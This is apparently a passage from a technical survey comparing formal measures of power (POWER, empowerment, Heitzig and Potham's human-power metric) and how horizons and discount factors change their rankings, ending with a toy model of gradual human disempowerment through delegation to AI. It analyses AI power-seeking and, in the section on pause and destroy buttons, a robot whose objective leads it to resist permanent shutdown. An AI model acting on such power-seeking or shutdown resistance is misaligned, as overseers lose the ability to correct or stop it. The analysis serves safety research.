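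*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about an agent's goals. It finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The upper limit on POWER that Turner and colleagues prove fits this finding. An agent that can reach any state in one step and stay there has the highest possible POWER for every goal distribution and discount factor.

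## Horizon effects when reachable states are counted without goals

A POWER score depends both on a set of goals and on how far ahead the evaluator looks, so either could cause a ranking reversal. Empowerment helps to separate the two because it depends on a planning horizon but not on goals. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. The measure is meant to quantify this kind of preparedness.

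Formally, empowerment is a *channel capacity*, the largest number of bits that a sender can reliably send over a noisy channel. The agent's actions are the message, and the later state is what the receiver gets. An agent that can bring about any one of eight distinguishable states has 3 bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions don't affect the later state has zero.

### Counting the states within reach

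For *n-step empowerment*, the message is a sequence of *n* actions that the agent chooses in advance, and the signal received is the state after the last action. In a deterministic world, each sequence leads to exactly one state, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly *n* steps.

Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 100 cells, in which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. With *n* = 1, only the adjacent walls matter, and an agent in a tiny room can score the same as one in an open field. With *n* = 5, the scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits (about 11 to 46 reachable cells) and begin to show which positions are central. With *n* = 100, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores 6.64 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer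 one place to another.

The twelve-cell maze from the previous section, with its junction and long corridor, goes through the same stages:

| Steps *n* | Junction | Third corridor cell | Far end of corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cells (2.00 bits) | 3 cells (1.58 bits) | 2 cells (1.00 bit) |
| 2 | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 3 cells (1.58 bits) |
| 4 | 7 cells (2.81 bits) | 10 cells (3.32 bits) | 5 cells (2.32 bits) |
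| 6 | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 12 cells (3.58 bits) | 7 cells (2.81 bits) |
| 10 | 12 cells (3.58 bits) | 12 cells (3.58 bits) | 12 cells (3.58 bits) |

Empowerment is calculated without goals, but its ranking of the cells still changes with the horizon. The junction leads at one step, and the corridor cell leads from three steps to eight. The differences then disappear by *n* = 10. Recoverable differences in POWER also vanish as γ approaches 1, but POWER still separates the cells at every γ below 1.

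Permanent losses also behave alike under both measures. Someone confined to the last two cells of a dead-end corridor has 1 bit at every *n*. If the corridor were open, she would still have 1 bit at *n* = 1, but in Harris's 31-cell maze she would have 4.95 bits once *n* was large enough for her to reach every cell.

One drawback of a fixed *n*, which a discount factor avoids, is that anything more than *n* steps away has no effect on the score, however important it is. Salge and colleagues mention a world with a box that the agent can push, where the box adds nothing to the score if the agent is too far away to reach it within *n* steps.

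The choice of *n* therefore matters a great deal. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, call the time horizon the essential free parameter of empowerment and show that the environment can sometimes determine it. In the noisy linear systems they study, empowerment levels off as the period of control gets longer, because the effects of early inputs gradually fade. Only inputs within a recent window affect the final state, and the length of that window depends on how quickly the system responds. This result gives little guidance about irreversible decisions, because their effects do not fade.

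### Odd and even horizons

Turner and colleagues object that the score may not converge as *n* grows. They draw a small environment in which it depends on whether *n* is odd or even.

Suppose, for example, that an employee spends every other year at head office and can choose between two postings for each year in between. Starting from head office, she could be in either of two places after an odd number of years, so her empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number of years she must be at head office, so it is 0 bits. Her empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the horizon lengthens, although nothing about her situation has changed.

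With independent uniform rewards, her POWER is the same as for the school-leaver with a one-year posting abroad, so it has a limit. POWER averages over good and bad years, whereas *n*-step empowerment measures only a single year. The problem does not arise in Salge and colleagues' maze because the agent can stay where it is for a step, so it never loses access to a cell as *n* increases.

Their other objection concerns two states that have equal empowerment at every *n*, although one gives more control over the path. For example, two training schemes might each offer a choice of two one-year jobs followed by one of two permanent careers. In one scheme the job determines the career, while in the other either job can lead to either career. Both score 1 bit at every *n*. With independent uniform rewards, the flexible scheme has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The rigid scheme has the same POWER at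 the extremes of γ, where only the job or only the career counts. Flexibility helps only when both count, and at γ = 0.5 the rigid scheme's POWER is 0.617.

### Adding up several horizons

One way to avoid choosing a single *n* is to combine several. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define *discounted empowerment* as

E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …

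where E_n is *n*-step empowerment, λ is a discount factor, and the sum stops at the length of an episode. This also solves the odd-even problem. If the sum continues indefinitely, the employee at head office scores 1/(1−λ²), which is finite for every λ below 1.

The flattening matters less here too. Once an agent can reach every state, each further term adds the same amount to every state's total, so the differences from shorter horizons remain. In the twelve-cell maze at λ = 0.95, the third corridor cell scores 1.20 bits higher than the junction, even though the two tie at every *n* from 9 upwards.

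To test the measure as preparation for learning, Schneider and colleagues first trained agents in a small gridworld to seek states with high empowerment, then trained them to reach particular goals and compared how quickly they learned. With REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, preparation with a short horizon helped less, and too long a horizon also hurt. Their map for 32 steps is mostly flat, which leaves an agent little to learn from. Discounted empowerment did well without tuning the horizon *n*, and the results hardly changed with λ, which they fixed at 0.95.

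The benefit depended on the algorithm, and PPO, a more advanced method, showed no clear improvement. The results support mixing horizons when the suitable horizon for an environment is unknown. However, they concern learning speed in one kind of gridworld and do not establish that λ = 0.95 is the right weight for measuring power.

### Doorways and room centres

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use the discount factor γ to set a random stopping time. At each step, the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, so it runs for an average of one step at γ = 0.5 and 19 steps at γ = 0.95. The agent begins by choosing a plan, which can react to what happens along the way. Empowerment is the most information that the state at the stopping time can carry about the chosen plan.

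They calculated this score for every cell of 8×8 gridworlds divided by walls. At γ = 0.5, the high-scoring regions include a central doorway and the middle of the room on either side. At γ = 0.95, the high scores are around the doorway. In a grid without walls, the centre scores highest.

Ji and colleagues explain the doorway's advantage with a result about repeated attempts. Their score measures how many fewer attempts an agent needs to reach a given later state when it repeats one plan than when it picks a plan at random each time. In a doorway, the choice between left and right largely determines which cells the agent can reach soon. In the middle of a room, the nearby cells are easy to reach, but the cells in the other room are all some distance away, and they matter more the longer the process runs.

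The maps cover only two values of γ, so they do not show where the change occurs. The doorway's lead would also shrink again at higher values. If an agent can stay in any cell, every cell's score approaches the logarithm of the total number of cells as γ approaches 1.

This version of empowerment has one horizon effect that POWER lacks. Ji and colleagues find that *K* permanent outcomes one step away give a score of γ log *K*. A choice among four permanent jobs therefore scores 0.2 bits at γ = 0.1 and 1.98 bits at γ = 0.99. The score at γ = 0.1 is low only because the process usually stops before the agent has moved. POWER leaves out the current state and divides by γ, so with independent uniform rewards the same choice scores 0.8 at every discount factor.

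### From attaining goals to empowerment

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects empowerment to a goal-based measure from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. That measure is based on how likely a person would be to attain each of many goals if she pursued it.

Suppose an agent has one of four equally likely goals, and no outcome satisfies more than one of them. If the agent can reliably achieve its goal, an observer can work out the goal from the outcome, so the outcome carries 2 bits of information about the goal. The goal affects the world only through the agent's actions, so those actions must be able to carry at least 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generalize this argument to prove that goal-based power guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, even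 when the agent does not always succeed.

The converse does not hold. In the paper's example, a robot can connect a person's controls either to her four goals or to a board of seven switches that do not affect those goals. With the board, she can attain none of her goals, yet her empowerment over three steps is 9 bits, compared with 3.70 bits when the controls are connected to her goals.

A longer window makes this worse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole paths through the states, so every step with the board adds 3 bits. At 30 steps the board scores 90 bits and the alternative 6.92, although her ability to attain her goals is the same as at three steps. Counting only final states would stop the growth, since seven switches have only 128 settings, but the board would still score higher, at 7 bits to 2.32.

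In 50,000 randomly generated situations, empowerment and the minimum implied by goal-based power tended to rise together, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings). The test favoured agreement because every outcome was somebody's goal. Each situation lasted a single step, so the test doesn't show whether the agreement holds over longer windows.

Their results all assume a window of *T* steps, within which the person keeps one goal and everyone can see the full state. Because the window is finite, the measure needs no discount factor. Success at any step within the window counts equally, but success even one step later counts for nothing. With yearly steps and a ten-year window, someone who needs twelve years to qualify as a surgeon has no power to become one under this measure. The framework also excludes goals with no end date, so a goal such as never entering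 a certain room fits only if it means staying out until the window ends.

### What goal weights add

When each goal rewards a single state, POWER itself becomes a count of reachable states. Assume a deterministic world in which the agent can stay anywhere, and let W_n(s) be the total probability of the goals whose rewarded state lies within *n* steps of *s*. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ) × [W₁(s) + γW₂(s) + γ²W₃(s) + …]

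A rewarded state *d* steps away enters the sum at W_d and contributes γ^(d−1) times its probability. If every state is equally likely to be the rewarded one, W_n is the share of states within *n* steps. POWER then differs from discounted empowerment only in scale and in using shares instead of logarithms. In the twelve-cell maze, the logarithms move the reversal from γ ≈ 0.51 to λ ≈ 0.66 because they give more weight to the junction's early lead of four cells to three. Looking ahead causes the reversal itself, as well as the fading of recoverable differences and the persistence of permanent losses.

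Ji and colleagues prove a related result for evenly spread goals. In an environment with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees a minimum expected reward once the agent learns its goal. But a state with more empowerment doesn't always have more POWER. Suppose one state lets the agent choose between two permanent outcomes with certainty. Another offers three, but the agent gets the one it chooses only 80% of the time, with failures split evenly between the other two. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit against 0.66), but with independent uniform rewards the second has slightly more POWER (0.675 against 0.667).

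When goals are uneven, even the minimum can disappear. Ji and colleagues show that a state can have any amount of empowerment and still be useless for the goals an agent might have. Empowerment ignores some differences between states, since it counts only states the agent can tell apart, but people can perceive many differences they don't care about. The goal weights determine how much each reachable state adds to the score, and the horizon determines whether the agent reaches it in time for it to count.

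The ranking of two states can depend on whether the horizon is a fixed window or a discount rate, as well as on its length. In the earlier example of uneven goals, half of the goals reward one of the two dead ends in the twelve-cell maze. The junction gives access to 60% of the goals by weight within one step and 75% within four, while the third corridor cell gives access to 15% and 90%. An undiscounted four-step window therefore ranks the corridor cell higher. POWER is still higher at the junction for every γ below 1, because it also includes the three earlier steps, in which the junction has a large lead.

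## A metric of human power with two discount factors

POWER applies one discount factor to everything after the state it scores. Over many years, two delays matter. A person may wait a long time to attain a goal, and a change in what she can attain may lie far in the future. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, August 2026) gives each delay its own discount factor. Heitzig and Potham propose their metric of human power as an objective for an AI system, which they call the robot. The robot would try to raise human power without knowing what anyone wants.

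### From one goal to a whole population

The metric has four levels. At the lowest, a goal is a set of states in which a person would have what she wants, such as all the states in which she works as a surgeon. Her *goal-attainment capability* C for that goal is 1 if the current state fulfils it and 0 if the current state is terminal and does not. Otherwise

C(s) = γ_h × the expected value of C in the next state.

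If she is certain to attain the goal in *d* steps, C is γ_h^d. If she might fail, C is the average of γ_h^d over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, with 0 for those where she never succeeds. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so options she would never find add nothing to C, though they can add to POWER.

*Individual power*, measured in bits, combines all her possible goals:

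I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty and without delay has 3 bits of power. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 and rewards reliability. At the recommended value of 2, a 50% chance of attaining each of the eight goals gives only 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 partly for its symmetry. With *k* mutually exclusive goals, full control then gives log₂ *k* bits, and an even lottery over the outcomes gives −log₂ *k* bits.

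*Present aggregate power* combines people:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

The parameter ξ sets how much inequality between people lowers their aggregate power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2, while two people with 4 bits and 2 bits have 1.68. If both have 1 bit and one of them loses hers, no gain to the other can restore the aggregate to its earlier level.

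Finally, *long-term power* combines dates and possible futures. If P_k is aggregate power *k* steps from now,

L = −log₂ (expected value of [P-shortfall now + γ_r × shortfall one step later + γ_r² × shortfall two steps later + …]^ρ),

where the shortfall at step *k* is 2^(−ηP_k). It is large when people have little power and close to zero when they have a lot. The parameter η sets the aversion to unequal power over time, and ρ the aversion to uncertainty.

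The two discount factors can differ widely. If γ_h is low and γ_r is high, a society scores well when people in each of the coming decades can quickly get what they want. If γ_h is high and γ_r is low, the score depends on what people alive now could attain over their lives, and very little on what their children will be able to attain.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) had already used both factors. It did not discount a goal attained at the next step, and it built in a model of human behaviour in which people expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. It fixed ξ at 1 and required η to exceed 1. The 2026 paper takes the behaviour model as an input, derives the formulas from axioms, leaves ξ and η open, and adds ρ. With ρ = 1, the two versions combine dates in the same way, so they rank futures identically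 if they assign each person the same power.

### What γ_h does to slow goals

A goal's contribution to individual power is C^ζ, so the exponent applies to delay as well as to risk. At γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a further delay of 100 steps multiplies the contribution of a goal that is certain to be achieved by 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.134. About 7.5 goals with this extra delay contribute as much as one without it. Squaring halves the effective horizon, from 100 steps to about 50.

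The table gives the number of delayed goals that together weigh as much as one near goal:

| Further delay | γ_h = 0.9 | γ_h = 0.99 | γ_h = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 8.2 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 100 steps | 1.4 billion | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 steps | 3 × 10⁹¹ | 540 million | 7.4 |

For any γ_h above 0, a large enough number of delayed goals outweighs the near ones. POWER lacks this property, because later options cannot add more than the weight of the later steps. Suppose a school-leaver must choose between four careers she could enter now and thirty she could enter 100 steps later. At γ_h = 0.99, the two sets give her almost equal power. The four near careers give her more at 0.98, and the thirty distant ones give her more at 0.995.

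This makes the list of goals as important as the discount factor. A distant career listed as eight separately attainable specialisms can outweigh a near career listed as one goal. The 2026 appendix acknowledges that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggests treating every state as a possible goal instead.

That choice can make distant states together count for more than near ones, despite the discounting. Suppose the school-leaver has two options at every step and no two paths ever meet. She can then reach 2^d different states in *d* steps, and each contributes γ_h^(2d). Their total contribution is (2γ_h²)^d, which grows with distance whenever γ_h is above 0.71. At γ_h = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps, or about five once γ_h is squared, but if her tree of options runs for 100 steps, the last ten account for 99% of the sum. The contribution would still grow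 with distance if she had a 10% chance of making a mistake at every step.

The 2026 paper gives a practical reason for keeping γ_h below 1: goals can become irrelevant before people attain them. A discount factor also avoids the sharp cut-off in the finite-window measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use. With yearly steps and γ_h = 0.99, the goal of becoming a surgeon keeps 79% of its full contribution even if reaching it takes twelve years.

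### What γ_r does to later losses

Now suppose aggregate power is 3 bits and then falls permanently to 0. Setting η = ρ = 1 and letting the future run on indefinitely, a loss that begins after *d* steps lowers long-term power by

log₂ (1 + 7γ_r^d) bits

compared with keeping 3 bits forever. The 7 arises because the shortfall rises from 1/8 to 1, an increase of seven times its original size.

| Loss begins | γ_r = 0.9 | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.999 |
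|---|---|---|---|
| now | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
| after 10 steps | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| after 100 steps | 0.0003 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| after 1,000 steps | less than 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0004 | 1.8 |

The loss from the same collapse 100 steps away is more than half of its full amount at γ_r = 0.99 and practically zero at 0.9. Changing γ_h would not alter these figures if the bits at each step stayed the same.

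Larger losses still affect the score when they are further in the future. Each step of delay reduces a large loss by roughly log₂(1/γ_r) bits, or 0.0145 bits at γ_r = 0.99. A loss of 3 bits therefore starts to fade from the score after about 200 steps, and a loss of 30 bits after about 2,000. The effective horizon is 100 steps in both cases, so it understates how far ahead a severe loss can influence the score.

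The discount factor γ_r also determines whether earlier gains in power can compensate for later losses. A future with 5 bits for 100 steps and 0 bits afterwards ranks higher than one with 3 bits forever when γ_r is below about 0.977, and lower when γ_r is above it. Raising the temporary 5 bits to a million moves this threshold only to about 0.979. Above that, no amount of power during the first 100 steps can make up for the later loss, because a step's shortfall cannot go below zero.

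Scores at different values of γ_r are not comparable because the weights in L do not add up to 1. For example, a constant 3 bits scores −0.32 at γ_r = 0.9 and −3.64 at γ_r = 0.99, although people's situation is the same.

The sum causes a more serious problem when a future can end, because every additional step with finite power adds a shortfall and lowers L. At γ_r = 0.99, if people keep 3 bits for 100 steps and the model then stops, L is 0.66 bits *higher* than if they kept 3 bits forever. If the modeller instead represents the end as a state that lasts forever with 0 bits, L is 1.8 bits lower. An evaluator who cares about extinction therefore needs to use the second representation. The choice matters more when γ_r is higher, because the steps after the end then carry more weight.

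### Two kinds of delay

The 2026 paper imposes *delay invariance* at several levels of the metric. Under this condition, multiplying every goal-attainment capability by the same factor must not change the ranking of situations, because a slowdown that affects all goals equally should not change which situation gives people more power.

This requirement largely determines the formulas. Only a power of C satisfies both it and the other axioms for individual power. On the logarithmic scale, multiplying every C by a common factor changes each person's power by a fixed number of bits. A factor of 0.99¹⁰⁰, for example, lowers each person's power by 2.9 bits and, with ξ = 1, lowers aggregate power by the same amount. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version had a similar requirement for added uncertainty that reduces every chance of success by the same proportion.

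Real delays meet this condition only approximately. Another axiom requires every state to fulfil at least one possible goal, and a goal that the current state already fulfils has C = 1 however long the others are delayed. If the school-leaver has one such goal and eight she could attain at the next step, delaying the eight by 100 steps lowers her power by about 2.1 bits instead of 2.9.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also claims that the robot's policy discourages disempowerment even in the far future. The robot chooses an action with probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is the action's score for long-term power and β_r sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores. The paper argues that a delay subtracts the same constant from every score, which leaves those differences unchanged.

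This is true of delays in attaining goals, apart from the complication above, but it does not generally hold when the loss of power itself comes later. Suppose one action preserves 3 bits forever and another preserves them for only 100 steps. People have power during those 100 steps under either action, and the shortfalls from those steps enter the sum for both. If γ_r is low, these shortfalls far outweigh the later difference. With β_r = 5, the robot prefers the first action by about 570 to 1 at γ_r = 0.99, but is almost evenly divided between the two at γ_r = 0.9.

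The constant-shift argument would work if the waiting period added nothing to the sum, which would require people to have unlimited power during it. Suppose they have 20 bits of power for the first 100 steps, and then either 3 bits or 0. At γ_r = 0.9, the two scores then differ by 2.7 bits, close to 3. If people have only 10 bits during the wait, the scores differ by only 0.03 bits.

A weaker version of the claim holds. Under the axiom of *prefix independence*, adding the same initial period to two futures cannot change which one ranks higher. The safe action therefore always scores higher if the actions differ only in the later loss of power. But at γ_r = 0.9, an extra 0.003 bits of power in the first step would outweigh the permanent loss 100 steps later, so discouraging distant disempowerment in practice requires a high γ_r.

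The axioms of *impatience* and prefix independence together lead to a constant discount factor γ_r below 1. Impatience requires the score to rise when two consecutive steps swap places so that the one with more power comes first. If γ_r were 1, the swap would make no difference. Impatience is a choice about values, and adopting it rules out giving all dates equal weight.

### Uneven power over time

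Heitzig and Potham also want the robot to avoid large swings in human power. Suppose aggregate power alternates between 1 bit and 5 bits, for an average of 3. With η = 1 and γ_r close to 1, this counts the same as a steady 1.9 bits. With η = 2, it counts the same as a steady 1.5 bits. A higher η gives more weight to periods of low power whenever they occur, while γ_r sets how much less later periods count.

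This protects the population as a whole, but not each person over their lifetime. If one person has 1 bit of power and another has 5, aggregate power at each date is the same whether they swap places at every step or never swap. The main version of the metric therefore gives both arrangements the same score, even though the same person is always weaker if they never swap.

An appendix to the 2026 paper describes an alternative that first combines each person's power over her lifetime and then combines the results across people. Each person would have her own discount factor for later power, which could reflect her life expectancy. Under this alternative, with ξ = 2, η = ρ = 1 and very little discounting, the arrangement in which people take turns scores 0.83 bits higher than the other. With ξ = 1, the two arrangements still tie.

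Heitzig and Potham kept the original order mainly for practical reasons. It provides a figure for the power of everyone alive at a given date, which helps compare generations, and it gives the robot a reward at each step, which learning algorithms can use.

### Confirmation, pausing and permanent loss

The metric can make a robot ask for confirmation before it obeys. In the paper's example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, but at every step she has a 10% chance of pressing the wrong button. The robot acts only after she has made the same choice *k* times in a row. If her answers conflict, the process starts again. A larger *k* prevents more mistakes but takes longer.

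With γ_h = 0.99, her capability for whichever goal she has is 0.891 at *k* = 1, 0.964 at *k* = 2 and 0.958 at *k* = 3. It is highest at *k* = 2, so the robot asks back once. For γ_h close to 1, the best *k* is approximately ln(1 − γ_h)/ln(error rate). At an error rate of 10%, this gives *k* = 1, 2 and 3 for effective horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham reported *k* = 3 for the same numbers. Their earlier formula did not discount the first round of questions, so the penalty for asking twice was smaller. A small change in when discounting starts thus changed the robot's behaviour.

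The example sets γ_r to 0, so the robot gives no weight to the person's later power, and its caution comes entirely from γ_h. The 2025 paper predicts that a higher γ_r would lead the robot to ask more questions, because the person keeps the power to choose until the robot acts.

Another example concerns a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds to her options. Pausing the robot costs her its help for a while, but destroying it costs her that help forever. Working through the formulas with ξη = 1 gives the highest probabilities of use, per step, at which the robot would leave each button working:

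| γ_r | Pause button | Destroy button (if the chance of a pause is 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.1% | 0.94% |
| 0.99 | 9.2% | 0.086% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | 0.0085% |

The robot's tolerance for being paused hardly changes with γ_r, but its tolerance for being destroyed falls about tenfold each time the effective horizon grows tenfold. This distinction between recoverable and permanent losses, which also appeared with POWER, is awkward here because it means that a more patient robot resists permanent shutdown more strongly. It does so because it counts its own help as part of human power.

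Both papers suggest reducing people's dependence on the robot by including in its world model a chance of breakdown at each step that is larger than 1 − γ_r. At γ_r = 0.99, this chance would be more than 1% per step, so the robot would expect to fail, on average, within its effective horizon. Arrangements that work only while the robot is running would then score less well.

The 2025 paper also considers whether the robot should give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it leaves her with one attainable goal instead of 100. At γ_r = 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if her probability of taking it is below about one in a million per step. At γ_r = 0.9, the same approximation gives a threshold of about eleven in a million. These thresholds also depend on the assumed number of goals, and neither paper estimates such numbers for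 real people.

### Evidence from a small gridworld

Of the two papers, only the 2025 one includes an experiment. Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and a simulated human in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated the human from part of the grid. Her goal could be any open cell, and the robot did not know which. They first trained a model of her behaviour for each goal, then trained the robot to increase her long-term power. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

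The result shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour without information about a person's actual goal. It provides no evidence about the choice of horizon, because both discount factors were 0.99 in every run. The experiment also did not test the aggregation across people, because it included only one human.

A longer effective horizon (γ_r closer to 1) also makes the calculation harder. If the robot plans only *H* steps ahead, the 2025 paper's bound on the resulting error is proportional to γ_r^H. This factor falls to 1% after 459 steps at γ_r = 0.99, compared with 44 at γ_r = 0.9. The rest of the bound grows rapidly as γ_r approaches 1.

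The 2026 paper is theoretical and contains no experiments. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests of the approach, and methods for estimating the metric in large environments, to a companion paper. They also call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach, including in the models of human behaviour and the sets of goals on which every score depends.

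## A constructed society that delegates decisions to AI

People could have more options every year and still lose the means to steer the institutions they depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause this without a sudden takeover or any plan by the AI systems. Whether a measure of power shows a net gain or a net loss can then depend on the discount rate, because the gain is immediate and the loss comes later.

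### How people could prosper and lose influence

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people: firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI systems do most of the work, institutions no longer need people in this way, and deliberate steering becomes harder too, since a strike by replaceable workers puts little pressure on employers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

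Attempts to protect people can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would still have money to spend, but they would depend on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*. People have substantial wealth, perhaps more than today, but less and less say in what the economy produces and what governments do. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

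Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set two conditions for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must lose both meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilization and any realistic way of restoring that influence. Handing decisions to AI systems does not meet these conditions if people keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They regard some loss of control as a normal part of life and care most about whether people can recover from it.

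The likelihood of any of this is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress in AI will continue uninterrupted. The model below takes the risk as given and shows only how the time horizon affects the score.

### Nine outcomes with a risk, or three without

All the numbers in this model are invented. The model treats a society as a single agent with one goal, which leaves out conflict and inequality. Each step lasts a year.

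Under *delegation*, AI systems run most institutions, and people can choose among nine outcomes each year. After each year, there is a 1% chance that people permanently lose control and from then on get an outcome unrelated to their goal. Under *retention*, people make the decisions themselves. They can choose among only three outcomes, but they never lose control.

If rewards are independent and uniform, the best of nine outcomes averages 0.9, the best of three averages 0.75, and an outcome unrelated to the goal averages 0.5. Retention therefore has a POWER of 0.75 at every discount rate.

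For delegation, the calculation needs the share of the total weight that falls on years in which people still have control. Year *k* has weight (1−γ)γ^(k−1), and the chance that control has lasted until then is 0.99^(k−1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all years gives (1−γ)/(1−0.99γ). Substituting γ = 1/(1+ρ) turns this into ρ/(ρ + 0.01), so

POWER(delegation) = 0.5 + 0.4 × ρ/(ρ + 0.01).

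| Discount rate ρ | Effective horizon | Weight on years with control | Delegation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,001 years | 9% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 1.5% | 68 years | 60% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 34 years | 75% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 21 years | 83% | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Retention scores higher than delegation at discount rates below about 1.67% a year, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 61 years. Above that rate, the ranking reverses.

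The reversal occurs at five thirds of the yearly chance of a lapse, as long as the numbers of outcomes stay the same. If that chance were 3%, the ranking would reverse at 5%, and if it were 0.1%, at 0.17%. Nobody knows the real chance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant estimates the chance of catastrophe from lost human agency at 10% if current practice continues and 5% with practical countermeasures, but these are one person's estimates and not yearly rates.

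More choice under delegation lowers the discount rate at which the preference reverses, but only to a limit. The reversal occurs at 1.25% with 19 outcomes instead of nine, and at 1% with an unlimited number. An evaluator with a discount rate below 1% therefore prefers retention however much choice delegation offers. The limit exists because the best possible reward is 1, and people already average 0.9 with nine outcomes.

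The formula covers a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden lapse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes the concern as a narrowing of the actions through which people can influence the systems around them. Suppose the advantage of choosing over taking a random outcome starts at 0.4 and shrinks by 1% every year, instead of disappearing suddenly. The expected reward in each year is the same as in the sudden case, so POWER is the same too. After 47 years people do about as well as if they had three outcomes to choose from, and after 87 years as if they had two.

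The assumption that retention is perfectly safe is more questionable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which limit AI to protect human influence may lose ground to countries that don't. If this pressure creates a 0.2% chance each year that retention permanently lapses, the ranking reverses at a discount rate of 1.13% instead of 1.67%. At a discount rate of 0.1%, retention's score falls from 0.75 to 0.58, only slightly ahead of delegation. If the yearly chance of a lapse exceeds 0.625%, delegation scores higher at every discount rate.

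### A chance of regaining control

Now suppose that in every year after a lapse, people have a chance *r* of regaining control. They can lose it again later, with the same 1% chance each year. The share of the weight on years with control becomes

(ρ + r)/(ρ + 0.01 + r).

The discount rate and the yearly chance of recovery affect the score only through their sum, so adding one percentage point to either has the same effect. An evaluator who discounts at 3% and believes that a lapse is permanent gives delegation a score of 0.80, and so does one who discounts at 1% and believes that people have a 2% chance of recovery each year. A high discount rate therefore has the same effect on the score as assuming that a permanent loss is temporary.

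Each percentage point added to the recovery rate *r* also lowers the discount rate at which the ranking reverses by one percentage point. Once *r* reaches about 1.67%, delegation scores at least as high as retention at every discount rate, so reversibility can matter more than the choice of horizon. At that level, lapses last 60 years on average and periods of control last 100, so people are in control 62.5% of the time in the long run, just enough for their average reward to reach 0.75. At a discount rate of 0.1%, recovery at this rate raises delegation's score from 0.54 to 0.76.

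However, an average lapse of 60 years could cover most of someone's life. In POWER, other generations' gains can make up for that person's loss because the model treats all generations as one agent.

The formula also assumes that recovery never gets harder, the assumption that work on gradual disempowerment most often challenges. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a process in which governments keep moving staff and money from long-term planning to the latest crisis. Experts leave, officials hand more decisions to AI systems, and eventually no institution has the skills to take those decisions back.

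Suppose that in each year after a lapse, people have a 2% chance of regaining control and a 2% chance of permanently losing the ability to regain it. Half of all lapses then become permanent. Without the risk of permanent loss, a 2% chance of recovery would put delegation ahead at every discount rate. With that risk, retention is ahead again at rates below 1%. As the discount rate ρ approaches zero, delegation's score falls towards 0.5 because a lapse eventually becomes permanent. Permanent losses also determine the score in Turner and colleagues' long-run results.

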